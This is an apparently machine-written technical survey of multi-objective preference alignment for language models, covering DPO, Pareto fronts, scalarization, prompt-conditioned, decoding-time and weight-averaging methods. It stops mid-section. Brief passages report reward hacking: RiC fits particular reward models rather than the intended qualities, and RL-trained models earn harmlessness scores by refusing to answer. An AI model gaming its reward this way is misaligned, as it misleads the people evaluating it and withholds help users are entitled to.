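# Multi-objective preference alignment of language models in parameter space

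## Why one training run gives one balance of preferences

Multi-objective preference alignment means training a language model to satisfy several conflicting human preferences. People want a chatbot to be helpful, harmless, concise and sometimes funny, but more of one quality often means less of another, since a thorough answer is rarely short. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows three replies from one system to a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. When all the emphasis is on helpfulness, the reply lists game from ducks to bears. When the emphasis is split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness, the reply includes a reminder about licences and local law. When all the emphasis is on harmlessness, the system declines to answer. Users differ in how much of one quality they would give up for another, so a hunter and the operator of a children's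 app would choose different replies.

Ordinary preference training produces one balance of preferences per run. One family of solutions works "in parameter space", producing a new balance by doing arithmetic on the weights of already trained models. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a neural network's behaviour depends on them.

### Fine-tuning from human comparisons

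A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers first train it to predict text and then to imitate good answers, which gives a starting point called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes as a dominant approach.

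Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the standard recipe. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks one as better ($y_w$) and the other as worse ($y_l$). From many such pairs developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, a second network that returns a score, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

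This loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

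The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the new model puts probability on text that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and because an unpenalised model tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

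The problem has an exact solution. For any one prompt, a little algebra turns the quantity to maximise into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores 2 points above another gains a factor of about 7.4 in relative odds; at $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is about 55.

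Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it runs over every possible text. The trick behind direct preference optimization (DPO) is to avoid needing it. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with the language model's own score $s_\theta$ in place of $r$:

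$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights being trained, and $s_\theta$ is positive when the model gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does. Each training step raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, with larger changes for pairs that the current model ranks incorrectly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, and in tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as RLHF.

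Both routes end in a single ranking of answers, and that ranking already contains a trade-off. A labelled pair records only which answer the labeller preferred. If the labellers mostly chose thorough answers over short ones, the model learns that trade-off between helpfulness and brevity, and a user who prefers short answers cannot change it.

### Several scores and one weighted sum

Developers can make the trade-off explicit by scoring each quality separately. Each quality is then an objective, and each response receives a reward vector $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ with one entry per objective. Suppose four fine-tuned versions of the same model have these average scores for (helpfulness, brevity): A (8, 2), B (6, 5), C (3, 8) and D (5, 4).

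D is a bad choice for everyone, because B is both more helpful and briefer. B therefore Pareto-dominates D, which means that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. No outcome dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front, where one objective can improve only if another gets worse.

Choosing among the three takes information about the user. The usual form for it is a set of preference weights $\mu$, non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the usual way to apply them is linear scalarization, which collapses the reward vector into one number, $\mu^\top\mathbf{r} = \sum_i \mu_i r_i$. The table gives the result for three weightings. (E is a fifth model, which comes in below.)

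| Model | Scores | μ = (0.3, 0.7) | μ = (0.55, 0.45) | μ = (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| B | (6, 5) | 5.3 | 5.55 | 5.8 |
| C | (3, 8) | 6.5 | 5.25 | 4.0 |
| D | (5, 4) | 4.3 | 4.55 | 4.8 |
| E | (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Among the first four, C is best when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.5, B between 0.5 and 0.6, and A above 0.6. A user who changes the weight by slightly more than 0.1 can therefore switch from the briefest model to the most long-winded one.

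Researchers also need to compare whole sets of models, and the common measure is hypervolume, the area of score space that a set dominates, measured from a reference point. From (0, 0), the front in the example covers a strip 3 wide and 8 high, another 3 wide and 5 high, and a last one 2 wide and 2 high, so its hypervolume is 24 + 15 + 4 = 43. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (2025) lists hypervolume among its benchmark metrics for this kind of training. A hypervolume means little without its reference point. From (2, 2), the same three models have a hypervolume of 15, and A contributes none of it. Some papers, such as *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), also measure the area between the front and an ideal point, for which lower is better.

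### The outcome that no weighting selects

If E (5, 5) replaces B and D, it is on the front because A is less brief and C is less helpful. A user who dislikes both extremes would pick E, but no weighted sum selects it. E scores 5 under every weighting, while A scores $2 + 6\mu_1$ and C scores $8 - 5\mu_1$, where $\mu_1$ is the weight on helpfulness. The higher of A's and C's scores is lowest at $\mu_1 = 6/11$, where both are about 5.27, still above E's score. Geometrically, E lies below the straight line from A to C, in a dent in the front.

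*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a mining example of the same situation. Two sites each yield one mineral, and a third yields both but less in total. An owner may prefer the third, say because it serves more kinds of client, even though no set of mineral prices would make it worth the most. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) list the assumption of linear weighting among the limitations of their own method because real preferences may not combine linearly.

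How much this matters for language models is less clear than the example suggests. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) repeats the standard warning that a fixed weighting can miss concave parts of the front, whereas *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a theorem that linear scalarization can reach every point. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, reconcile the two. Weighted sums can miss points when policies are deterministic, meaning they always act the same way in the same situation. If policies may randomise, the set of achievable average scores is convex, and weighted sums cover the whole front. In the example, a coin flip between A and C averages (5.5, 5), which dominates E.

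Language models randomise their replies, so the theorem applies to them, at least if training can reach any mixture of replies. But if half the replies are long and half are curt, a user who wanted a medium-length reply each time never gets one.

Randomising brings a second difficulty, which Qiu and colleagues call a lack of controllability. Every mixture of A and C lies on one straight line, so all of them tie at $\mu_1 = 6/11$, and at any other weighting the optimum is pure A or pure C. The KL penalty makes the change from C to A gradual as $\mu_1$ rises. If a model could answer only as A or as C, and the reference model did each half the time, the formula for $\pi^*$ would give odds of $\exp((11\mu_1 - 6)/\beta)$ in favour of A. At $\mu_1 = 0.7$, those odds are about 5.5 to 1 with $\beta = 1$, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the model would almost always answer as A.

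Other ways of scalarizing do reach E. Tchebycheff scalarization, which Qiu and colleagues favour, minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on each objective. The best score here is 8 on both objectives, so with equal weights the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for A, 2.5 for C and 1.5 for E, and the method selects E. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while holding the others above chosen thresholds. If brevity must be at least 5, E is the most helpful model that qualifies. Both methods change which point the user gets, but each training run still gives only one, because someone has to fix the weights or thresholds before it starts.

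### What it costs to cover the front

Multi-objective RLHF is the direct application of all this. Developers train one reward model per objective, choose $\mu$, and run ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*_\mu(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\mu^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In this formula $\mu$ is a constant, and the trained model has no input through which a user could supply a different weighting. The model therefore sits at one point of the front, and reaching another point requires changing $\mu$ and training again. *SURF* (2026) notes that gradient-based methods built for several objectives also typically return one solution per run, so the limitation is not specific to reinforcement learning.

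So $M$ weightings require $M$ training runs and $M$ stored models. Rame and colleagues treat this compute-heavy approach as the baseline their method has to match. They argue that $M$ must be large, since a small change in preference can move the best solution a long way (as it did between A and C). Lee and colleagues measured the time this takes for LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. Eleven runs, with preference weights of 0, 0.1, ..., 1, took 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Rewarded soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters, took 18.53 hours. Lee and colleagues' own method, which trains a single model and specifies the weighting in the prompt, took 8.95 hours.

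The gap widens quickly with more objectives. Steps of 0.1 give 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. At about 9.3 hours a run, the three-objective grid would take over 600 hours, even for a model that is small by 2026 standards.

Making each training run faster reduces total compute only in proportion. Zhou and colleagues extended DPO to a weighted sum of rewards and cut the training time for one model from 13.8 GPU hours to 4.0 on a safety task, and from 34.0 to 9.4 on long-form question answering. Their loss still contains the weighting as a constant, so each weighting needs its own model, and they trained six to draw the safety front. A developer who does not know in advance which weightings users will ask for still has the same problem, although each model takes about a third of the GPU time.

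### Models as points in a space of weights

The parameter-space solution treats a model's weights, listed in a fixed order, as a point $\theta$ in a space with one dimension per weight, or several billion dimensions for the models above. Fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point $\theta_0$ to a new point $\theta_1$. The displacement, $\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0$, is the task vector. Because it is a list of numbers, anyone who has it can scale it, add it to another task vector from the same starting point, or subtract it.

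In practice, the displacement often has a restricted form because many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA). These freeze each large weight matrix $W$ and learn only a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, thin matrix $B$ and a short, wide matrix $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million, so a separate adapter for each objective takes little storage.

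If two runs from the same $\theta_0$ produce a helpful model and a brief one, any weighted average of their weights is also a model, and computing it requires no training. The mathematics of RLHF and DPO does not guarantee that this model behaves like a compromise between the two. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the midpoint between two good models could in principle produce gibberish. Rewarded soups relies on the finding that this usually does not happen when both models are fine-tuned from a shared start. A later line of work trains a linearized model, a first-order approximation of the network around $\theta_0$, in which the effects of separate updates on the output add exactly.

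## Choosing where the user's preference enters the system

A user's preferred weighting of the objectives can enter the system in four places. Developers can put it in the training loss and train a separate model for each weighting. They can put it in the prompt, so that a single model reads it together with the question. They can apply it to the model weights by averaging experts that each learned one objective. Or they can apply it during decoding, when the system combines several sets of probabilities to choose each token (a word or piece of a word).

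These options differ in the number of training runs, the number of models to store, the time per token, and the work needed when a user requests a weighting nobody planned for. Parameter-space methods are worth using only if they beat the alternatives on some of these measures.

### Through the training loss

Multi-objective RLHF puts $\mu$ into the reward. MODPO, the extension of DPO by Zhou and colleagues, puts it into the DPO loss. The difficulty for DPO is that a labelled pair gives a verdict on one objective only. MODPO therefore takes its pairs from one objective, say helpfulness ($r_1$), and brings in another, say harmlessness, through a reward model $r_2$ that developers train beforehand. If $\Delta$ stands for the better answer's value minus the worse answer's, the loss is

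$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\mu_1}\big(\Delta s_\theta - \mu_2\,\Delta r_2\big)\Big)\Big].$$

A model that is optimal for the weighted sum has $\Delta s_\theta = \mu_1 \Delta r_1 + \mu_2 \Delta r_2$. Subtracting $\mu_2\Delta r_2$ and dividing by $\mu_1$ leaves $\Delta r_1$, the gap that the Bradley–Terry model uses to predict helpfulness labels. So a model that fits those labels through this loss is optimal for the weighted sum. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the answer labelled more helpful leads by 1 point on helpfulness but trails by 3 on harmlessness. The optimal $\Delta s_\theta$ is then −1, so the trained model favours the answer labelled less helpful.

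MODPO achieves the threefold saving in GPU hours per model that Zhou and colleagues reported because it samples no responses during training. Developers also train $r_2$ only once and reuse it for every weighting. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues found a larger saving. Training five models took 514 GPU hours with MODPO and 2,273 with multi-objective RLHF. On labels generated by reward models, MODPO was generally better than multi-objective RLHF on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, possibly because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to score well by refusing to answer. However, Zhou and colleagues used only automatic graders.

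ParetoHqD is meant to train each extra model with so little compute that the number of weightings hardly matters. Gu and colleagues score an existing dataset with the reward models and keep the responses on or near its Pareto front. For each weighting, they then draw a ray through score space and fine-tune a model on the 100 responses closest to it. With both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ray for $\mu = (0.3, 0.7)$ starts at the ideal point (1, 1) and passes through (0.3, 0.7), so moving along it lowers the first score by 0.7 for every 0.3 it lowers the second. They call this ray a preference direction, but it is different from the unit vector $v$ below. In a second stage, a few of the new models generate more responses, and each model trains further on the 50 best matches.

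The ray is used to reach non-convex parts of the Pareto front, which a weighted sum can miss. A model can get around this problem by randomising, but that doesn't help when choosing training data, because a single response cannot be a mixture of two others. When Gu and colleagues built a dataset whose front had a non-convex part, selection by weighted sum took no examples from that part.

Producing eleven models took 56 GPU hours in total. Generating the extra responses took 83.5% of that time, which doesn't increase with the number of weightings, and each additional weighting adds about 0.8 GPU hours. The hypervolume was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for multi-objective RLHF and 0.51 for MODPO, but those two methods used only five weightings, and a sparser front covers less area.

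*ParetoHqD* reduces collapsed responses almost entirely by using a small, clean training set, although Gu and colleagues blame linear scalarization for the higher rates in other methods. They counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. The rate was 7% for ParetoHqD, 14% for MODPO and between 31% and 50% for the other methods. When they chose the 100 training examples by weighted sum, which is linear scalarization, the first-stage collapse rate was 6.7%, compared with 6.1% when they chose them by ray. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset gave 36%.

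### Balancing gradients instead of rewards

A weighted sum can also go wrong during training. Each objective has a gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that improves it fastest, and a large gradient can outweigh a small one. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, looks for a step that improves every objective. It combines the gradients $g_i$ into the step $\sum_i \alpha_i g_i$, choosing non-negative numbers $\alpha_i$ that sum to one and make $\lVert\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\rVert$ as small as possible.

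For the gradients $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1)$, the minimum-norm combination has $\alpha_1 = 1/17$. This gives a step of (4/17, 16/17), and both objectives improve at the same rate, 16/17. An objective close to its optimum has a short gradient, so it can slow down one that still has far to go. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO) proposes dividing each gradient by its length first. The step becomes (1/2, 1/2), and the objectives improve at rates of 2 and 1/2, so the one with more left to gain improves faster.

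On Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, GAPO reached average scores of 7.5 for helpfulness and 7.9 for harmlessness on one test set. Plain MGDA reached 7.3 and 5.9. Training on helpfulness alone gave 9.5 and −11.8, which shows a severe conflict between the two objectives. GAPO computes its gradients from only the last layer of the network to save memory.

GAPO does not take a user's preference as input and returns one balanced model. A variant called P-GAPO weights each objective's normalized gradient by the user's preference $\mu_i$, taking the step $\sum_i \mu_i\, g_i/\lVert g_i\rVert$. Unlike GAPO's step, this one is not guaranteed to improve every objective. With $\mu = (0.8, 0.2)$, it makes the second objective worse whenever the cosine of the angle between the gradients is below −0.25, which is reasonable for a user who cares little about that objective. P-GAPO mostly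 beat multi-objective RLHF at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8, where there is less to balance.

*MGDA-Decoupled* applies the idea to DPO, without reward models or reinforcement learning, and adjusts for how quickly each objective is converging. This is meant to be fairer than a fixed weighting, which can neglect objectives that are harder to optimise. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, it had the highest win rates against reference responses, overall and on each objective. Balancing gradients can improve the result of a training run, but P-GAPO still needs a separate run for each weighting.

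### Through the prompt, as target scores

A model that takes the user's preference as part of its prompt does not need retraining for a new weighting. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, expresses the preference as scores. The model is trained to produce a response given the prompt and that response's reward vector. A user then writes the scores they want the answer to have.

Users can ask for a combination of scores that no answer could get. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A few words cannot summarise the play well, so no training example pairs such a prompt with such scores. The model has to extrapolate, and its output may be uncontrolled. Users can't easily avoid this because the attainable scores depend on the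 question, and a very short answer might be perfect for "What is the capital of Peru?"

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues, also writes target scores into the prompt. Developers must know the range of each reward and choose a rule that turns preference weights into targets. RiC's performance collapsed when Lee and colleagues rescored its answers with reward models not used in training. This suggests that RiC had learned to score well on particular reward models more than to improve the qualities they were supposed to measure.

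### Through the prompt, as a direction

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), the method of Wang and colleagues, avoids impossible requests by having the user specify a preference direction rather than target rewards. The direction $v$ is a unit vector over the objectives, and the score of a response with reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ is $v^\top \mathbf{r}$. Any set of possible responses has a highest-scoring one, so every direction has an attainable best response.

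DPA starts with a reward model that returns ten numbers. Wang and colleagues added a linear output layer to Mistral-7B and trained it to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings in two datasets. It therefore learns from absolute ratings rather than from comparisons, as the reward model described earlier does. Five outputs correspond to the attributes in HelpSteer, where people rated 37,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other five correspond to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 100, then reduced the ten outputs to two objectives. Verbosity is the HelpSteer attribute, and helpfulness is the average of UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

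With two objectives, $v$ is a point on the unit circle, so a single angle specifies it. During training, Wang and colleagues drew angles uniformly from −45° to 0°, that is, from $v \approx (0.71, -0.71)$, where a one-point increase in verbosity cancels a one-point gain in helpfulness, to $v = (1, 0)$, where only helpfulness counts. They left out positive weights on verbosity because the two scores rise together, so a model trained for helpfulness gets wordier anyway.

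Suppose a user picks $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ and the model has written two answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Score with v = (0.8, −0.6) | Score with v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 70 | 60 | 56 − 36 = 20 | 70 |
| Short | 62 | 40 | 49.6 − 24 = 25.6 | 62 |

The short answer scores 5.6 points higher, although it is less helpful. A user with the preference vector (1, 0) would get the long answer, and the choice changes at a preference angle of about −22°.

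Although $v$ can have negative entries, here it differs from preference weights only in notation. If brevity is defined as verbosity with the sign flipped, the direction becomes (0.8, 0.6). Dividing both entries by 1.4 gives preference weights of (0.57, 0.43), which rank answers the same way. By the same conversion, DPA's range of angles corresponds to brevity weights from 0 to 0.5, so the model never trained for someone who cares more about brevity than about helpfulness.

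Wang and colleagues trained with rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and learning only from the best. In each round after the first, they drew 5 directions for every prompt and had the current model write 16 responses for each direction. They kept only the response with the highest $v^\top\mathbf{r}$ for each direction, so the 80 responses to a prompt gave 5 training examples. They then fine-tuned a model to predict each kept response from the prompt, with $v$ written into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation.

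For the first round, Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM model to generate the responses, because an ordinary fine-tuned model ignores a direction in its prompt and would give much the same answers for every direction. They drew 80 responses per prompt from the SteerLM model, asking for various combinations of scores. DPA therefore depends on SteerLM for its first round, even though it drops SteerLM's interface.

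Training took four rounds of about 60 GPU hours each. Every round restarted from the original fine-tuned checkpoint and used the half of the prompts that the sampling model had not seen, which prevented the model from repeating memorised answers. About 15% of the training data were original UltraFeedback responses, included to limit the loss of general ability.

Wang and colleagues tested DPA in ten directions on 2,000 prompts, scoring the answers with its own reward model. From the first round onwards, DPA's front dominated both SteerLM and Zephyr-β, a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B, and each round's front dominated those of earlier rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO.

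Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo score responses by different criteria, so fitting one closely does not guarantee a good score from the other. This is plausible because the same reward model chose every training example and then scored the results, so matching its quirks counted as an improvement. They acknowledge that DPA could inherit the faults of a biased reward model, and could produce harmful content if the reward model fails to detect it. The AlpacaEval result is therefore the better guide to quality, while the first test mainly shows that users can adjust one model's balance of helpfulness and length by changing two numbers.

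### Which preferences to train on

Any model that takes preferences from its prompt has to be trained on a sample of them. DPA samples preferences evenly over a range of angles, while MAESTRO, the single-model method of Lee and colleagues, adjusts the sampling during training. MAESTRO's prompts state the weights in words, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning trains the model on the weighted sum of the rewards.

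To show why the selection matters, Lee and colleagues drew the weights from Dirichlet distributions, which produce sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With two objectives, the distribution has two parameters. Setting them to (5, 5) produces mostly even weightings, (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, and (0.5, 0.5) makes uneven ones common. Of the three, (5, 5) gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. To choose well, a developer would have to know in advance which weightings will be difficult, and that depends on the objectives.

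MAESTRO sets an adversary against the model. At each step the model answers a small batch of prompts under weightings from the current distribution, and the adversary raises or lowers each parameter $a_i$ to make low-scoring weightings more frequent:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i\, e^{-\eta\, \hat g_i},$$

where $\hat g_i$ estimates how much the average score would rise if $a_i$ rose, and $\eta$ sets the speed. The model then trains on weightings from the new distribution. An adversary free to choose any distribution would put everything on the single worst weighting and jump to another as soon as the model improved. Bounds on the parameters keep the practice spread out. For the adversary's purposes, each response's score on an objective depends on how it compares with the rest of the batch, so an objective with larger numbers does not dominate.

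On LLaMA-2-7B, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives that Lee and colleagues tested. After training on one pair, the model could also trace most of a front for another pair when only the prompt changed, and it covered a range of behaviour four to five times as wide as the untrained base model did with prompting. This is a strong result for a single model, and it sets a higher standard for methods that store several. The gap over plain prompting may be smaller with today's models, because seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 follow instructions poorly by current standards.

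### At the decoding step

Decoding-time methods leave every model's weights alone and change how the system picks tokens. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains one expert per objective and combines their probabilities. The reason to expect this to work comes from the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty. If expert $k$ is optimal for its own reward, then $\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r_k/\beta)$, and since the preference weights sum to one,

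$$\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\mu_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\mu^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta\big) = \text{the optimum for } \mu, \text{ up to a constant}.$$

This is exact for whole responses, but a system that generates text has to apply it one token at a time. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one after each token differs from rescaling them once over all possible responses, so the result is an approximation.

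Suppose the helpful expert gives odds of 6 to 1 for opening with "Sure" rather than "Sorry", and the harmless expert gives odds of 1 to 6. With equal weights, the combined odds are even. With $\mu = (0.8, 0.2)$, they are $6^{0.8} \times 6^{-0.2} = 6^{0.6}$, or about 2.9 to 1 for "Sure". The user can set any weighting without further training, but every expert has to process every token.

Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, do without the experts as well. Their method runs one untouched model several times per token, each time with a different preference described in the prompt. How much a description raises the probability of a token serves as a stand-in for a reward:

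$$\hat r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{token}\mid x, c_k)}{\pi(\text{token}\mid x)},$$

where $c_k$ is a description such as "use concise language" and both probabilities take the text so far into account. MATO adds up these rewards as the response grows and shifts weight to whichever preference is falling behind, multiplying each of the user's weights by $\exp(-\hat R_k/\tau)$, where $\hat R_k$ is the running total and $\tau$ a constant, and rescaling them to sum to one. It then combines the probabilities much as MOD does and sharpens the result with 80 small optimisation steps per token.

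The rebalancing can conflict with the weights a user requests. Suppose a user asks for weights of (0.8, 0.2) and the running totals are 3 and 1. With $\tau = 1$, the value that Luo and colleagues use, the new weights are about (0.35, 0.65), so for the next token the system gives more weight to the preference that the user cared less about. A larger $\tau$ keeps the weights closer to the request but protects neglected preferences less.

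Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 queries with four preferences each, such as a style or a level of expertise, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-8B as the model, 75% of MATO's answers scored at least 3 on all four preferences, compared with 70% when the preferences were written into the prompt and 43% for the untouched model. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the model what the user wanted. MATO helped more clearly in varying the balance between two objectives. For humour and helpfulness, plain prompting produced a ragged front, and MATO produced a much better one. The methods that required training produced smooth fronts, but with lower scores overall.

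### What each choice costs

Published training times are a poor basis for comparing methods across papers. RiC took 3.4 hours in Luo and colleagues' tests, 20 GPU hours in Lee and colleagues' and 132 in Gu and colleagues'. The ranking of methods also changes between papers. Rewarded soups took slightly less time than RiC in Lee and colleagues' tests but seven times as much in Gu and colleagues'. The number of training runs is a safer guide because the method's design determines it.

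Time per token is easier to compare, since Luo and colleagues measured it for several methods in one study. A single trained model took 0.05 seconds, MOD took 0.12 and MATO took 0.16, or 0.12 to 0.15 when its separate passes ran in parallel. A 500-token answer would therefore take 25 seconds with the single model, 60 with MOD and 80 with MATO without parallel passes. Because MATO is slower, avoiding training is a saving only at low volume. If an hour of training costs as much as an hour of inference, RiC's 3.4 hours of training would be offset after about 220 such answers.

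Running an averaged model takes no more compute than running a single model, because the averaging happens before any text is generated. But Wang and colleagues point out that the operator must store all the experts and compute a new average for each new weighting. A server with many users at different weightings would have to keep switching models, while a prompt-conditioned model can serve them all at once. However, because the experts are separate, adding an objective only requires training one more.

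The table compares the options for $n$ objectives and $M$ weightings.

| Where the preference enters | Examples | Training runs | Stored models | Cost per token | New weighting | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Multi-objective RLHF, MODPO, P-GAPO, ParetoHqD | M (short ones for ParetoHqD, plus shared data generation) | M | One model (0.05 s) | Train another model | Retrain every model that should reflect it |
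| Prompt | SteerLM, RiC, DPA, MAESTRO | 1 (DPA repeats it for four rounds) | 1 | One model (0.05 s) | Change the prompt | Usually retrain the model |
| Weights | Rewarded soups | n | n | One model, after averaging | Compute a new average | Train one more expert |
| Decoding, with experts | MOD | n | n | n models (0.12 s for two objectives) | Change the mixing weights | Train one more expert |
| Decoding, with prompts only | MATO | 0 | 1 | One model run n + 2 times, plus optimisation (0.16 s) | Change the mixing weights | Write a description |

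## Interpolating the weights of models trained on separate rewards

Rame and colleagues named rewarded soups after model soups, an earlier method that averages models trained on the same objective with different settings to get one more reliable model. Their own procedure has three stages:

1. Start from one pre-trained model and fine-tune $n$ copies separately with reinforcement learning, each on a different reward. This gives the experts $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$.
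2. Draw many sets of coefficients $\lambda$, non-negative and summing to one. For each set, build the model $\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$ and score it on some validation prompts with the user's own reward. Keep the best.
3. Answer the user's prompts with that model.

Only the second stage depends on the user, and it requires generating and scoring text but no training. The training runs are independent, so different teams could carry them out on data they don't share.

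The coefficients $\lambda$ multiply model weights, while the preference weights $\mu$ multiply scores. When the user's preference is known, setting $\lambda = \mu$ is a convenient shortcut, but it is not guaranteed to give the best averaged model.

### The two hypotheses

Let $R_k(\theta)$ be the average score of model $\theta$ on objective $k$. The first working hypothesis is linear mode connectivity. For every set of coefficients and every objective,

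$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

Earlier researchers defined linear mode connectivity for a single loss, calling two networks linearly connected if performance does not collapse on the straight line between their weights. Rame and colleagues extended the term to several rewards. Under their definition, if the helpful expert scores 8 on helpfulness and the harmless expert scores 3, the model made by averaging their weights equally must score at least 5.5. Its harmlessness score must also be at least the average of the two experts' harmlessness scores.

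The second working hypothesis, Pareto optimality, is that the set of all interpolated models, $\{\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\}$, is a Pareto coverage set, meaning that it contains a model for every combination of scores on the Pareto front. If so, then for any preference weights $\mu$, some interpolated model maximises the $\mu$-weighted sum of rewards. This follows because any model that maximises the sum must be on the front, since a model that dominated it would have a higher sum, and the coverage set contains a model with the same scores.

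The first hypothesis compares interpolated models only with the experts, while the second compares them with every model that training could have produced. A method can therefore satisfy the first by a wide margin and still fail the second. Nobody knows the true Pareto front of a language model, so Rame and colleagues check the second hypothesis against the front that multi-objective RLHF reaches with the same training settings.

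### Why the experts need a shared start

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when the networks compute the same function. For example, suppose networks P and Q each have two inputs and two hidden units, and each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. In P, unit 1 passes on the first input with an output weight of +1, and unit 2 passes on the second input with an output weight of −1. Q has the same two units in the opposite order, so it gives the same outputs as P. But when their weights are averaged, both units have an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

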